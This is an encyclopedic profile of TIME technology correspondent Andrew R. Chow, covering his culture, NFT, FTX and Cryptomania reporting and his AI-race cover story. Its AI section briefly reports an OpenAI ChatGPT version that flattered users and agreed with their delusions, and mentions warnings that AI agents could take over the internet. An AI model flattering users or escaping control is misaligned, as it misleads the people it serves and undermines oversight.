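# Andrew R. Chow, from culture reporter to TIME technology correspondent

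## Career from the New York Times culture desk to TIME's AI beat

Andrew R. Chow is an American technology journalist at TIME magazine. He began as a culture reporter, then covered cryptocurrency (digital money recorded on a shared ledger that no bank or government runs), and now reports mainly on artificial intelligence from Washington. His book *Cryptomania* is about the cryptocurrency boom and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed exchange FTX. He has written about the competition between AI companies with Billy Perrigo, a TIME colleague in London. Much of his reporting in 2026 has been about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, and the people who live near them or work on them.

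Simon & Schuster, the publisher of *Cryptomania*, credits Chow with four TIME cover stories, including one on the race among AI companies and a profile of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The publisher doesn't date this count. If it predates February 2026, when TIME ran Chow's cover story on opposition to data centers, he has now written at least five.

Most of what is in print about Chow's career comes from TIME, which employs him, or Simon & Schuster, which sells his book, and both have reason to flatter him. The publisher calls the Buterin profile "prescient", and TIME's editor in chief and executive editor call Chow and Perrigo "agenda-setting" in *Growing TIME’s AI Coverage* (Jacobs and Altman, 2026). Such sources are good evidence for his job titles but not for the quality of his work. The main outside source is Talking Biz News, a trade site that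 follows job changes in business journalism. Its notice on Chow is a few sentences long and cites no one.

### Before TIME

Chow graduated from Harvard College. *Time taps Chow on the biz and tech team*, a trade-site notice by Ahmed (2022), has the fullest list of his earlier jobs. At the New York Times, he was an assistant and a reporter on both the culture desk and the Express desk, which handles fast-moving online news. Ahmed gives no years for these jobs and does not make clear which desk came first. Chow had presumably left the newspaper by February 2019, since his name was appearing regularly in TIME by then.

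He also freelanced for the music publication Pitchfork, NBC News, Brooklyn Magazine and the lifestyle site Refinery29, according to Ahmed. The publisher's shorter biography lists only the Times, Pitchfork and NBC News.

### Entertainment reporter, 2019

Chow joined TIME as an entertainment reporter. Neither Ahmed nor Simon & Schuster says when he moved, so the best evidence for the date is his bylines. His author page on TIME's website lists a continuous series of articles starting on February 5, 2019, when he and Raisa Bruner predicted the winners of that year's Grammy awards.

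One entry is dated much earlier, August 26, 2017. It is a guide to the final season of the television series *Game of Thrones*, by Eliana Dockterman, Megan McCluskey and Chow. But its summary refers in the past tense to a premiere in the first half of 2019, so TIME must have revised the page long after that date, and Chow may well have worked only on the later version. Early February 2019 is the safer date for the start of his regular work at the magazine, though he could have joined the staff some weeks before his first article.

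Between February 5 and March 1 he published eleven articles, alone or with a colleague, all about music, film or art. They included an interview with Boi-1da, a music producer with six Grammy nominations that year, and a piece on how *High Flying Bird*, a Steven Soderbergh film for Netflix, broke with the conventions of the sports movie. He also covered hard news, reporting on February 22 that the singer R. Kelly faced new criminal charges and noting that Kelly had been indicted in Illinois in 2002 after a similar tape emerged.

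Two of the eleven were about *Green Book*, a film about a Black pianist and his white driver in the segregated American South. On February 13, when the film was an Oscar favorite, Chow described its series of missteps on the way to the awards and the disputes over its authenticity and racial politics. On February 25, after it won best picture, he wrote about the win in the context of the Oscars' complicated history with movies about race, and reported that many people had compared it with the win for *Crash* in 2006.

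Chow and Cady Lang, another TIME reporter, wrote a listener's guide to Solange's album *When I Get Home* that appeared on March 1, 2019, the day the album came out. It covers the significance of the album's many collaborators and the singer's references to her Texas roots. Much of Chow's early work at the magazine is similar. Within a day or so of an event in popular culture, he explains what it refers to and why people are arguing about it.

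### From culture to technology

His title next changed in February 2021, when Sam Jacobs, then TIME's deputy editor, named him among seven employees whom the magazine would now recognize as staff writers. Lang and McCluskey were also on the list. Jacobs (2021) explained in *TIME Announces New Editorial Hires, Promotions and Roles* that the change was meant to make titles match the work people were already doing. The note doesn't specify a subject for Chow, but it does for others, such as Abby Vesoulis, who became a staff writer for economic policy, labor and the Treasury.

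In a notice dated May 20, 2022, Ahmed reported that TIME had made Chow a correspondent on its business and technology team. Unlike his earlier promotion, this one gave him a beat, a subject that a reporter covers continuously. According to Ahmed, he had already covered technology and business for the magazine, alongside entertainment and culture. The Buterin profile also suggests this, since Simon & Schuster places it some months before the cryptocurrency crash of 2022. Chow therefore began covering technology sometime between the spring of 2019 and the spring of 2022, before he received the new title.

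Chow's change of beat was complete by the summer of 2024, at least by number of articles. His author page at TIME lists twenty pieces from July 24 to September 11 of that year, of which sixteen are about AI, three are about cryptocurrency, and one is about the arrest in France of Pavel Durov, chief executive of the messaging service Telegram. The AI count somewhat overstates his focus on the subject, because fourteen of the sixteen are short profiles dated September 5 for that year's TIME100 AI, the magazine's annual list of influential people in the field.

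Many of these pieces still feature a performer or an artist. When Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris for president in September 2024, Chow wrote about the warning about the dangers of AI in her Instagram post. He interviewed the quarterback and activist Colin Kaepernick about starting an AI company. He profiled Scarlett Johansson as a public opponent of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In a profile of the researcher Kyogu Lee, he observed that the K-pop industry had been quicker to experiment with AI than the American music business.

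Chow also profiled Willonius Hatcher, who performs as King Willonius. Hatcher used generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code on request, to make one of the best-known songs of that summer's feud between the rappers Kendrick Lamar and Drake. The profile covered both music and technology. Chow's cryptocurrency pieces also dealt with everyday life. One was about pools and bathhouses that try to use the energy from Bitcoin computing, and another was about an app that its founder, Ben Leventhal, hoped would help restaurants.

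In its August 2025 issue, which carried the TIME100 AI list, TIME (2025) told readers that it was building up a team of AI reporters and introduced *In the Loop*, an AI newsletter by Perrigo and Chow. The two also wrote articles together. One from October 2, 2025, listed on TIME's *Andrew R. Chow* page, covered AI companies' move into video. OpenAI had just entered that market with its video product Sora, and Chow and Perrigo treated AI video as a possible next stage of social media and a possible new source of revenue.

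### Culture stories in 2026

TIME's *Andrew R. Chow* page lists fifteen articles published between February 4 and June 25, 2026. All but one are connected with AI. The exception, published on February 9, analyzes Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show and is the kind of culture piece Chow could have written in 2019. He read the performance as an exuberant tribute to Puerto Rico and to unity and, in the headline's words, as "An Act of Resistance".

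Four days later he used the television hospital drama *The Pitt* to introduce a story about AI in hospitals. The show's second season made AI a central source of tension among its characters. Chow compared the plot with real American hospitals, where staff were already using AI and arguing heatedly about it.

The two music stories are closer to investigations of a market. In the first, in late March, Chow reported that a surge of AI-generated "slop", slang for cheap material produced in bulk, was overwhelming music streaming platforms. Musicians were fighting back and warning of impersonation, among other things. The second, on June 17, covered one such impersonation. After the rock band Sons of Legion went viral, scammers used AI tools to pose as the band and cheat its fans. Together the stories describe how AI-made tracks compete with musicians for listeners and how impersonators exploit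 the trust a band has earned, with fans as the direct victims.

TIME filed the Bad Bunny and *Pitt* articles under entertainment and both music stories under business, which obscures some of the continuity in Chow's work. In May he also covered religion, with a report on "AI imams" and apps that help Muslims memorize the Quran, and an article on how *Magnifica Humanitas*, a text by Pope Leo XIV, clashes with President Trump's technology policy on matters such as autonomous weapons. Chow has written about culture throughout his career, but since 2019 he has moved from covering culture alone to writing mostly about how technology affects it.

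### The present role and TIME's AI team

Chow's present position is clearest from the memo that Sam Jacobs, by now editor in chief, and Alex Altman, the executive editor, sent to TIME's staff on August 31, 2026. Jacobs and Altman announced new hires and described them as an addition to a team that already had two correspondents on the AI beat, Perrigo in London and Chow in Washington. The enlarged team looks like this:

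| Journalist | Base | Title | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Chow | Washington | Correspondent | The AI beat |
| Billy Perrigo | London | Correspondent | The AI beat |
| Naomi Nix | Washington | Senior correspondent, from August 17, 2026 | Policy, regulation and the technology industry's political influence |
| Manisha Ganguly | London | Senior correspondent, from November 1, 2026 | AI and national security; profiles of leaders and policymakers |
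| Harry Booth | San Francisco, from January 2027 | Staff writer | AI laboratories, large computing companies and startups in the Bay Area |
| Charlie Campbell | Asia | Not stated | AI coverage from Asia |

Dayana Sarkisova, a senior editor, directs the coverage, and Chow works with her. Campbell reports to another editor, Gemma Fox. Nix came from the Washington Post, where she covered Meta and the social media industry, and Ganguly from the Guardian, where she was investigations correspondent. Both are to contribute to *In the Loop*. In August the editors planned to relaunch the newsletter within weeks and expand it to five days a week later in the year, more than two correspondents could write on top of their other reporting.

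For Chow, Nix's arrival matters most because the two work in the same city and their subjects overlap. Jacobs and Altman did not separate Nix's subjects from Chow's, and they assigned Nix regulation, which Chow's author page lists among his four subjects, along with crypto, AI and culture. The aggregator Newsroom America reported that at the end of October TIME ran a cover story by Nix from Ohio on the growing opposition among voters of both parties to AI data centers in their neighborhoods. Chow had written a TIME cover story on the same opposition eight months earlier.

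In another change to the Washington office, Molly Ball, a political journalist at the Wall Street Journal, will return to TIME as Washington bureau chief in January 2027. According to the memo on the appointment, published on November 16 in *WSJ's Ball returning to Time magazine* (Roush, 2026), Ball will edit and mentor the magazine's Washington reporters. The memo does not mention Chow or the AI team. Ball's main responsibility is national politics, so Chow may keep working with Sarkisova, but he is a Washington correspondent whose stories increasingly touch on elections, and he could plausibly end up with both editors.

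## Reporting on cryptocurrency and the book Cryptomania

Chow came to cryptocurrency through art. In early 2021, digital artists who had earned little from their work began to sell it as non-fungible tokens (NFTs). An NFT is a unique entry on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger that cryptocurrencies run on. Sellers usually offer it as proof of owning a digital file, though anyone can still copy the file.

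### NFTs and the artists who sold them

In *NFTs Are Shaking Up the Art World*, Chow (2021) explained how a sale worked. Artists joined an online marketplace, paid $40 to $200 to "mint" a token, usually on Ethereum, and put it up for auction. The marketplace typically kept 10% to 15% of the first sale. Some artists set up their tokens to pay them again at every resale. This appealed to people whose work drew visitors to Facebook and Instagram but earned them almost nothing there.

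One of them was Jazmine Boykins, a 20-year-old student in North Carolina who had been posting animations of Black life for free. In six months she sold more than $60,000 of NFT art. Andrew Benson, a Los Angeles artist with a day job at a software company, sold a video for $1,250 within ten days and then ten more works at similar prices. These sums are much smaller than the $69 million that a work by Beeple sold for at Christie's that March, but they are better evidence that NFTs could support working artists. Chow acknowledged that it might all be a bubble and reported that people were minting other artists' work without permission.

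By October he knew more about who was making money from NFTs. In TIME's *As the NFT Market Explodes Again*, he described how Monica Rizzolli, an artist in São Paulo, made $5.4 million in 48 minutes. But he also cited a study of the platform SuperRare, where the richest 15% of sellers accounted for 80% of sales by value. An auction of work by Black artists, including Boykins, raised less than half what its organizers had projected. The NFT market had shrunk by 90% in May and then recovered, and Chow wrote that "the death of NFTs was greatly exaggerated", a judgment that held only until the crash of 2022.

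### The profile of Vitalik Buterin

Vitalik Buterin, who was born in Russia and raised partly in Canada, wrote the plan for Ethereum in 2013. Ethereum is a blockchain with its own currency, ether. Besides recording payments, it runs programs called smart contracts, which carry out transactions without a middleman and made the NFT trade possible. In February 2022 Chow flew to a conference in Denver without knowing whether Buterin would speak to him, and interviewed him for 80 minutes in a hotel room.

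TIME published the cover story on March 18, 2022. Buterin hoped that Ethereum would support fairer voting systems and public works, and worried that greed would overtake those plans. In *The Man Behind Ethereum Is Worried About Crypto's Future*, Chow (2022) reported Buterin's dismay at overeager investors, displays of wealth and cartoon apes that sold for millions. Buterin also objected to voting systems that give the most votes to whoever owns the most tokens.

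Buterin's most concrete complaint was about fees. Ethereum can process only so many transactions at once, so users bid against each other for space. In the longer interview that TIME ran alongside the profile, he contrasted a fee of 8 cents with one of $18 and said that "the gamble-y stuff" was starting to price out "the cool stuff". One of his favorite projects paid a basic income of about $40 a month, but in a bad week the withdrawal fee could make the payment nearly pointless.

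Chow's publisher calls the profile prescient, which is about half right. Ether fell from a peak of $4,847 in November 2021 to about $897 in June 2022 (Fortune, 2022), a drop of 81%, and much of the speculation that Buterin deplored disappeared. But ether had peaked four months before the profile came out, and Buterin's warnings were mostly about what greed would do to Ethereum's purpose. The crash spread through loans between funds, lenders and exchanges. In the published interview, Buterin comes closest to that danger with a passing mention of "scams and hacks and ransomware".

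A technical forecast in the profile held up better. An Ethereum researcher promised that the network would switch within six months to "proof of stake", a way of securing the ledger that uses over 99% less energy. The network switched in September 2022, a few weeks late.

A columnist at CoinDesk (2022), a cryptocurrency news site, called the profile evenhanded and said the proof was that it had infuriated both believers and skeptics. One skeptic, the computer scientist David Rosenthal, called it "hagiography" in *Vitalik Buterin vs. Reality* (2022), on DSHR's Blog. The charge is too strong, since Chow wrote in the profile that Ethereum had polluted the air, enriched a few white men and served tax evaders and money launderers. Rosenthal had more reason to complain that Chow let Buterin treat these problems as risks to a good project.

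Both Chow and TIME had a financial interest in cryptocurrency. Chow disclosed in his profile of Buterin that he had bought less than $1,300 of ether in 2021. TIME accepted cryptocurrency for subscriptions and sold NFTs. It also released the issue containing the profile as an NFT, with support from the cryptocurrency company Circle (TIME, 2022).

### How FTX failed

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled two companies that customers had reason to think were separate. FTX, founded in 2019, was an exchange, where people bought and sold cryptocurrency and left their money on deposit. Alameda Research traded and invested on its own account. FTX failed in roughly five steps:

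1. FTX issued a token of its own, FTT. Alameda held a large amount of it, counted it as an asset at the market price and used it as security for loans.
2. Hidden code in FTX's software let Alameda take customers' money, as Roberts (2023), in *‘Going Infinite’ review*, notes. Gary Wang, an FTX co-founder, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that Alameda had a credit line of $65 billion on the exchange.
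3. When prices crashed in the spring of 2022, lenders asked Alameda for their money back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that it repaid them with FTX customers' deposits, at Bankman-Fried's direction.
4. In early November CoinDesk reported that Alameda had $14.6 billion in assets and that FTT made up more than a third of them. Binance, a rival exchange, then pulled out an investment of about $500 million. The price of FTT collapsed and customers rushed to withdraw.
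5. FTX could not pay them all. It halted withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022.

That month, in TIME's *The FTX Crash Will Have a Lasting Impact*, Chow gave an early estimate that FTX owed over $3 billion to a million creditors. At the trial a year later, prosecutors said about $8 billion in customer money alone was missing.

A hypothetical example shows why FTT was such poor collateral. An exchange issues a token that trades at $20. Its sister company holds 10 million of these tokens, worth $200 million on paper, and borrows $100 million against them. The lender requires the loan to stay at or below half the collateral's value. The sister company spends the $100 million on startup shares that it cannot sell quickly.

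| Token price | Value of the security | Largest loan allowed | Repayment due at once | Lender's loss if the company cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $200 million | $100 million | None | None |
| $10 | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | None |
| $5 | $50 million | $25 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| $2 | $20 million | $10 million | $90 million | $80 million |

Even the last column is optimistic, because it assumes that the lender can sell 10 million tokens without pushing the price down further. Unlike government bonds used as collateral, the token loses value when the borrower gets into trouble, because its price depends on confidence in the exchange, which has the same owner as the borrower.

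Now suppose the exchange holds $300 million in deposits. When the token reaches $5, the sister company secretly takes $75 million of that to repay its lender. The exchange has $225 million left, so it can cover withdrawals of up to three quarters of its deposits. But a crash in the exchange's own token is the kind of news that leads all its customers to ask for their money at once.

### The argument of Cryptomania

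Simon Element published *Cryptomania* in August 2024. The book covers twenty months of boom and collapse. According to Simon & Schuster's summary, it argues that Bankman-Fried "outflanked" idealists such as Buterin who wanted fairer and more democratic systems. Bankman-Fried pursued growth by any means, which attracted people who hoped to get rich. Blockworks' *‘Cryptomania’ reveals the true cost of SBF’s charitable facade* quotes Chow as writing that Bankman-Fried "was happy to take shortcuts in terms of security and centralization" if more people bought in.

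Chow also draws a parallel with the 2008 financial crisis, which he discussed that month in the Skeptic podcast episode *Andrew Chow — Cryptomania*. In 2008, banks repackaged risky mortgages into products whose dangers few buyers understood. In 2022, hedge funds, exchanges and lenders had borrowed from one another in hidden chains, assuming the market would keep rising. Cryptocurrency was supposed to remove predatory middlemen, but it created new ones with less oversight.

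The other half of the thesis is that people far from the trading desks were harmed. Chow had been reporting this since the month of the collapse. Liam Vries, a Zimbabwean artist whose work had appeared in Chow's October 2021 article on NFTs, turned to FTX when his sales slowed. He trusted it partly because he had seen its name beside luxury brands at Formula One races. FTX's failure froze his two ether, then worth about $2,260. Reporters for Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, independently found that many Africans had used FTX as a bank because it offered 8% annual interest. In *After FTX Implosion, Bahamian Tech Entrepreneurs Try to Pick Up the Pieces*, Chow (2023) found that local businesses in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, faced new distrust of financial technology.

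Cryptomania follows Owo Anietie, a Nigerian artist who had some success with a series of NFTs called AfroDroids and hoped to lift his family out of poverty. Chow cites an estimate that half of Africa's NFT community left after the crash. He writes that investing in Africa let Bankman-Fried play "both selfless philanthropist and digital colonizer".

Chow's earlier reporting suggests that the book puts too much of the blame on Bankman-Fried. The SuperRare figures show wealth collecting in few hands a year before FTX failed. Ether had lost four fifths of its value by June 2022, five months before the bankruptcy, and Chow wrote that November that the African NFT market was already slumping. Bankman-Fried took customers' money and made the losses much worse, but the idealists had already been losing ground to speculators, partly on Buterin's network.

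Bankman-Fried said he was making money for effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good per dollar. One of its ideas is "earning to give". In Michael Lewis's example, retold by a reviewer for The Conversation, a person who could become a doctor in Africa instead makes a fortune and pays for 40 doctors. In *Cryptomania*, Chow tests the idea against the experience of Christine, an FTX employee. She and many colleagues had stopped donating from their salaries, reasoning that they should invest the money and give away more later. She came to see that this looked the same as what a trader who only wanted money would do.

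Her story is good evidence about FTX but weaker evidence about effective altruism, since many of its followers donate every year. FTX's charitable fund did give out some money, and had committed about $160 million in grants by September 2022, though much of FTX's wealth turned out to belong to its customers.

Chow also discussed Bankman-Fried's "risk-neutral" attitude on the *Skeptic* podcast. A risk-neutral person accepts any bet with a positive average return, however likely ruin is. For example, a bet with a 51% chance of doubling all one's money and a 49% chance of losing it has an average return of 2%, but someone who takes it ten times in a row has only about a 0.1% chance of having anything left. A philanthropist might accept such odds with their own money, but FTX's customers had never agreed to them.

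Reviewers liked the book best where it moved away from Bankman-Fried. Publishers Weekly's review, "Cryptomania" (2024), called it a "scrupulous postmortem" and singled out the portraits of Anietie and Buterin. The review dated Buterin's decision to reduce his own share of Ethereum to 2022, but in the TIME profile Buterin traced it to the network's beginnings. Blockworks' columnist thought the chapters on Africa did more to humanize the collapse than any other book on FTX. Neither reviewer found much to fault except that the field was crowded, with Blockworks counting *Cryptomania* as the fifth book on Bankman-Fried. The endorsements on the publisher's page carry less weight because three of the six endorsers, including Molly Ball, have worked at TIME.

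### Michael Lewis's rival account

The best-known of those books is Lewis's *Going Infinite*, published in October 2023. Lewis spent hundreds of hours with Bankman-Fried, before and after the collapse, and portrays him as an odd, gifted man whose conduct stemmed from a higher calling. Lewis has also argued that FTX had a "great real business" at its core. Current Affairs asked the journalist Zeke Faux about that claim in *The Rise and Fall of Crypto Lunacy* (2023).

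There is a serious case that FTX ran out of cash before its investments paid off, and that it might have survived if November 2022 had been calmer. It earned about $1 billion in revenue in 2021 from trading fees. It had bought shares in the AI company Anthropic for $500 million, and its bankruptcy managers sold them for about $1.3 billion. In October 2024 a Delaware judge approved a plan to pay most customers about 119% of their claims.

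The trial record goes against the sympathetic part of Lewis's account. Ellison, Wang and another senior colleague pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. In November 2023 a jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, which require intent, not just carelessness. The judge sentenced him to 25 years and rejected the argument that he deserved leniency because customers would be repaid. He compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a lighter sentence.

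The 119% is also less generous than it sounds. McKinlay (2025) explains in *Securing the Rights of Cryptocreditors* that courts have often treated customers of the exchanges that failed in 2022 as general unsecured creditors rather than owners of their coins. FTX's plan so fixed each claim in dollars at November 2022 prices, when ether was about $1,260 and bitcoin about $16,900. A customer with two ether, as Vries had, would get about $3,000, but two ether cost about $4,570 in May 2026. A customer with one bitcoin would get about $20,000, a quarter of bitcoin's price that month.

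### The view that there was no ideal to betray

Rosenthal's objection is more fundamental than Lewis's because it applies to Buterin as much as to Bankman-Fried. In a post on DSHR's Blog, written months before FTX failed, he argues that a blockchain open to anyone cannot work without speculation. If joining were cheap, one attacker could pose as thousands of participants and take control, so taking part has to cost money. The participants who maintain the ledger therefore need to be paid, and because there is no central authority to collect payment from users, the network must pay them in its own currency. They have to sell that currency to cover their bills in ordinary money, and in Rosenthal's view people buy it only in the hope that its price will rise.

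If this is right, the greed that corrupted Ethereum came from within, and Chow's story of idealists and a villain misses the cause. Peter Howson goes further and considers the technology itself fraudulent and harmful to people and the planet. The Institute for New Economic Thinking has featured his book, *Let Them Eat Crypto*.

Chow's reporting contains a partial answer. John Samson Karanja, who runs a Kenyan company that supports blockchain startups, told him that people were using bitcoin and stablecoins, tokens that track the dollar, to protect their savings from weak national currencies. The Ukrainian government and aid groups raised over $100 million in cryptocurrency in the first three weeks of Russia's invasion. These examples count against Rosenthal's claim about buyers' motives, because the people involved wanted something other than a rising price. They do not show that a blockchain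 could do without speculation, since speculators largely paid for the networks' upkeep. Rosenthal does not deny that the idealists existed, and he credits Buterin's team with a "well-intentioned and careful effort" to cut Ethereum's energy use. He and Chow disagree about whether the idealists' plans could ever have worked.

Prices since then have not settled the matter. White noted in *I am Sam's low-level culpability* that bitcoin was back above $60,000 while Bankman-Fried awaited his sentence. That was close to its 2021 peak of about $69,000. By May 2026 it stood near $80,700, according to the price ticker on a translated copy of Chow's Buterin profile. Ether, the currency of the network on which Buterin had hoped to build fairer institutions, was at about $2,290, less than half its 2021 peak. Cryptocurrency survived FTX's failure, but Rosenthal would expect high prices as long as speculators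 keep coming, and high prices are little evidence of usefulness.

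## The argument about the AI race, made with Billy Perrigo

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. By February, Chow had moved from writing about FTX's collapse to writing about the AI boom. In their TIME cover story *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything*, Chow and Perrigo (2023) asked whether technology companies investing heavily in AI were repeating old mistakes.

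Chow and Perrigo used "arms race" to mean a commercial contest to release AI products, not a military one between states. They didn't coin the phrase. On January 11, *There's a brewing 'AI arms race'* (Daniel, 2023) had reported its use by Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush.

### Making the cover story

Edward Felsenthal, then TIME's editor in chief, asked for the story only about a week before it appeared, but much of the reporting was older. Chow and Perrigo told readers in an email that they had spent the previous few months interviewing people at every level of the industry, from chief executives to poor data labelers in Kenya, who mark up examples for AI systems to learn from. Perrigo probably did the Kenyan interviews, since TIME's *In the Loop* credits him with revealing that OpenAI had used low-paid Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic.

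Chow had covered cryptocurrency and Perrigo had covered social media, and they compared AI with both industries. They wanted to know whether AI companies were learning from those industries' public failures, and whether the excitement was just another wave of fast money that would disappear. They concluded that "this time is different" and that readers should be at least as concerned as excited.

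### How ChatGPT changed its rivals' plans

Chow and Perrigo reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, growing faster than Instagram or TikTok had. Until then, they explained, the big AI laboratories had mostly kept such tools to themselves while they studied the dangers. Then Microsoft committed $10 billion to OpenAI and began adding OpenAI's technology to the Bing search engine. Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard. Chow and Perrigo quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had announced on February 7 that a race was starting and that Microsoft would move fast.

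Other reporting supports this account. Fortune (2023) described Google as the more cautious company and cited an internal memo in which Google told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. The Week's *2023* (2023), a look back at the year, reported that Google admitted it had not believed Bard was ready for the public. The memo strongly suggests that ChatGPT affected the timing of Bard's release, though Google might have released a chatbot that year anyway.

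According to the cover story, the companies' hurry left them less time for safety research. Chow and Perrigo feared that AI companies would put growth ahead of safety, as social media companies had. Shontell (2023), Fortune's editor, had given a kinder account in January, writing that large companies were holding back partly because they feared regulators and partly because they didn't want to repeat the mistakes of social media. The two accounts are consistent if the companies had learned from those mistakes but disregarded the lesson once a competitor moved first.

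The best later evidence for the social media comparison comes from OpenAI. In 2025 it had to deal with a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with their delusions, and families have sued over the consequences. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, conceded to TIME that OpenAI had been optimizing for certain user signals "to a degree that wasn't appropriate" (Campbell, 2025). Chow and Perrigo co-wrote the feature that quoted him, *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year*. Social media companies ran into similar trouble when they chose posts by how strongly people reacted to them.

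### What they wrote about alignment

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. The cover story explained it with a well-known thought experiment in which someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach into paper clips, including living things. The AI does this because its instructions left out everything else people care about, not out of malice.

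Chow and Perrigo gave two figures, which describe the field in 2022 and early 2023. Conjecture, an AI safety company, estimated that only 80 to 120 people in the world worked full-time on alignment, while thousands of engineers worked on making AI more capable. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, nearly half of those who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

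Neither figure is very solid. Conjecture had an interest in showing that its field was neglected. Only about one in six invited researchers took the survey, and the median answer was 5%. But alignment researchers were still a small minority, even if their true number was several times higher.

They also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, who had called for caution in an interview with TIME in late 2022. He compared some of his peers to experimenters who don't realize they are holding dangerous material. Hassabis was warning as an insider, since Google was one of the companies in the race.

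Some critics of the industry accepted that there was a race but disagreed about its main danger. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) held that existing chatbots did not themselves threaten humankind but created immediate risks that companies and officials should address urgently. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and also wanted to focus on present threats first. Chow and Perrigo covered both immediate risks and threats to humankind, which made their argument less focused. It has still aged well, since AI companies now face lawsuits over present harms and their own leaders warn of losing control.

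### Whether AI was another bubble

People in a bubble tend to believe that "this time is different," and Chow had misjudged a bubble before, in his 2021 reporting on NFTs. A skeptic in early 2023 could point out that generative AI had attracted similar investors with similar promises, as NFTs had, and that its chatbots often got facts wrong.

Chow and Perrigo conceded part of this in the cover story, writing that a financial bubble was growing around AI but that the technology was real. They argued that AI differed from cryptocurrency because consumers already found it useful and it was improving quickly. The test of their thesis is therefore whether people kept using AI, not whether every investor made money.

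People kept using it. Campbell, Chow and Perrigo reported that by December 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, at least eight times its monthly total in January 2023. Cursor, a coding tool from a company founded in 2022, had reached $1 billion in annual revenue. The first NFT boom, by contrast, ended within months.

The financial evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI expected to lose $9 billion in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta announced plans to spend a combined $370 billion that year on data centers and other AI infrastructure. An analyst at J.P. Morgan calculated that to earn investors even a 10% return, the industry needed new revenue equal to $34.72 a month from each of the world's roughly 1.5 billion iPhone users, or some $650 billion a year.

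Some of the deals also resemble those Chow had covered in cryptocurrency, where companies propped up one another's value. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. A day later OpenAI announced that Oracle would build data centers for it in a partnership worth more than $300 billion. Oracle was to fill them with Nvidia's chips, so part of Nvidia's money could come back to it as sales. The share prices of Nvidia and Oracle jumped on the news. The investor Paul Kedrosky told TIME that the boom combined the ingredients of every earlier bubble.

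But unlike FTX, the largest spenders have very profitable businesses to fall back on. And a crash would not prove that the technology was a craze. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son lost more than $70 billion when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, but people kept using the internet.

Productivity is harder to judge. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told TIME that AI coding tools had helped the company nearly quadruple its yearly chip output while only doubling its staff. That would nearly double output per employee, but Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, and other factors also affect how many Nvidia can make. A much-debated MIT study from August 2025 found that 95% of companies had seen no return from their AI projects, though coding tools have improved a great deal since then. AI has lasted longer than a craze would, but at the end of 2025 many companies were still struggling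 to gain financially from it.

### The case for competition

Microsoft answered worries about speed by saying that customers were asking for the products. Scott Guthrie, an executive vice president at the company, compared the moment to the launch of Windows 95, when people lined up at midnight to buy it. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that his inbox was full of requests from chief executives. On this view, holding back a useful tool for another year also does harm, because people go without it.

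*The AI Arms Race That Wasn't*, an undated essay from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, disputes the metaphor. It reserves "arms race" for contests in which each side's advance forces the other to respond, such as the one between hackers and security software, and argues that most uses of AI are not like that. This is a fair point about how customers use AI, but Google's reaction to ChatGPT did follow that pattern.

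Later events give the defenders of competition considerable support. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a model said to rival American ones, built with less advanced chips. MiniMax, another Chinese company, tries to match OpenAI's services at around a tenth of the cost. Campbell, Chow and Perrigo also met people who had benefited. Risa Baron, who co-owns a jam company in San Diego, did work in about an hour that used to take several days. Two siblings in Brazil built an AI tool that helps pharmacists in more than 200 hospitals spot dangerous prescriptions.

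These benefits are real, but they don't resolve the complaint about safety. The speed that produced them also led OpenAI to release an overly agreeable chatbot to hundreds of millions of people before the company understood the flaw.

### The AI companies' call to slow down

In September 2026 the companies themselves accepted much of the 2023 argument. On September 12 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower improvement of AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk of xAI added, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counted the four biggest laboratories as supporters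 within nine hours.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the basic reason they hadn't slowed down, even if they all wanted to. Two companies each have a new model and can either test it for six months or release it now.

| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A earns $5 billion, B earns $5 billion | A earns $2 billion, B earns $7 billion |
| **A releases now** | A earns $7 billion, B earns $2 billion | A earns $4 billion, B earns $4 billion |

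Company A earns $2 billion more by releasing now, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and earn $4 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had tested first. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions at one company don't solve it, because a company that waits alone earns the least.

The proposals of September 2026 fit this logic. Huamani and Chan (2026) explained in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the proposals depend on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. The White House, which did not want to lose the country's lead over China, had encouraged the race, and President Trump pushed back against the slowdown.

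OpenAI put off its stock market listing for the year while it continued its safety work, but in mid-September Anthropic was still racing toward its own, which Huamani and Chan described as potentially record-breaking. A listed company can still slow down, but its shareholders will expect growth.

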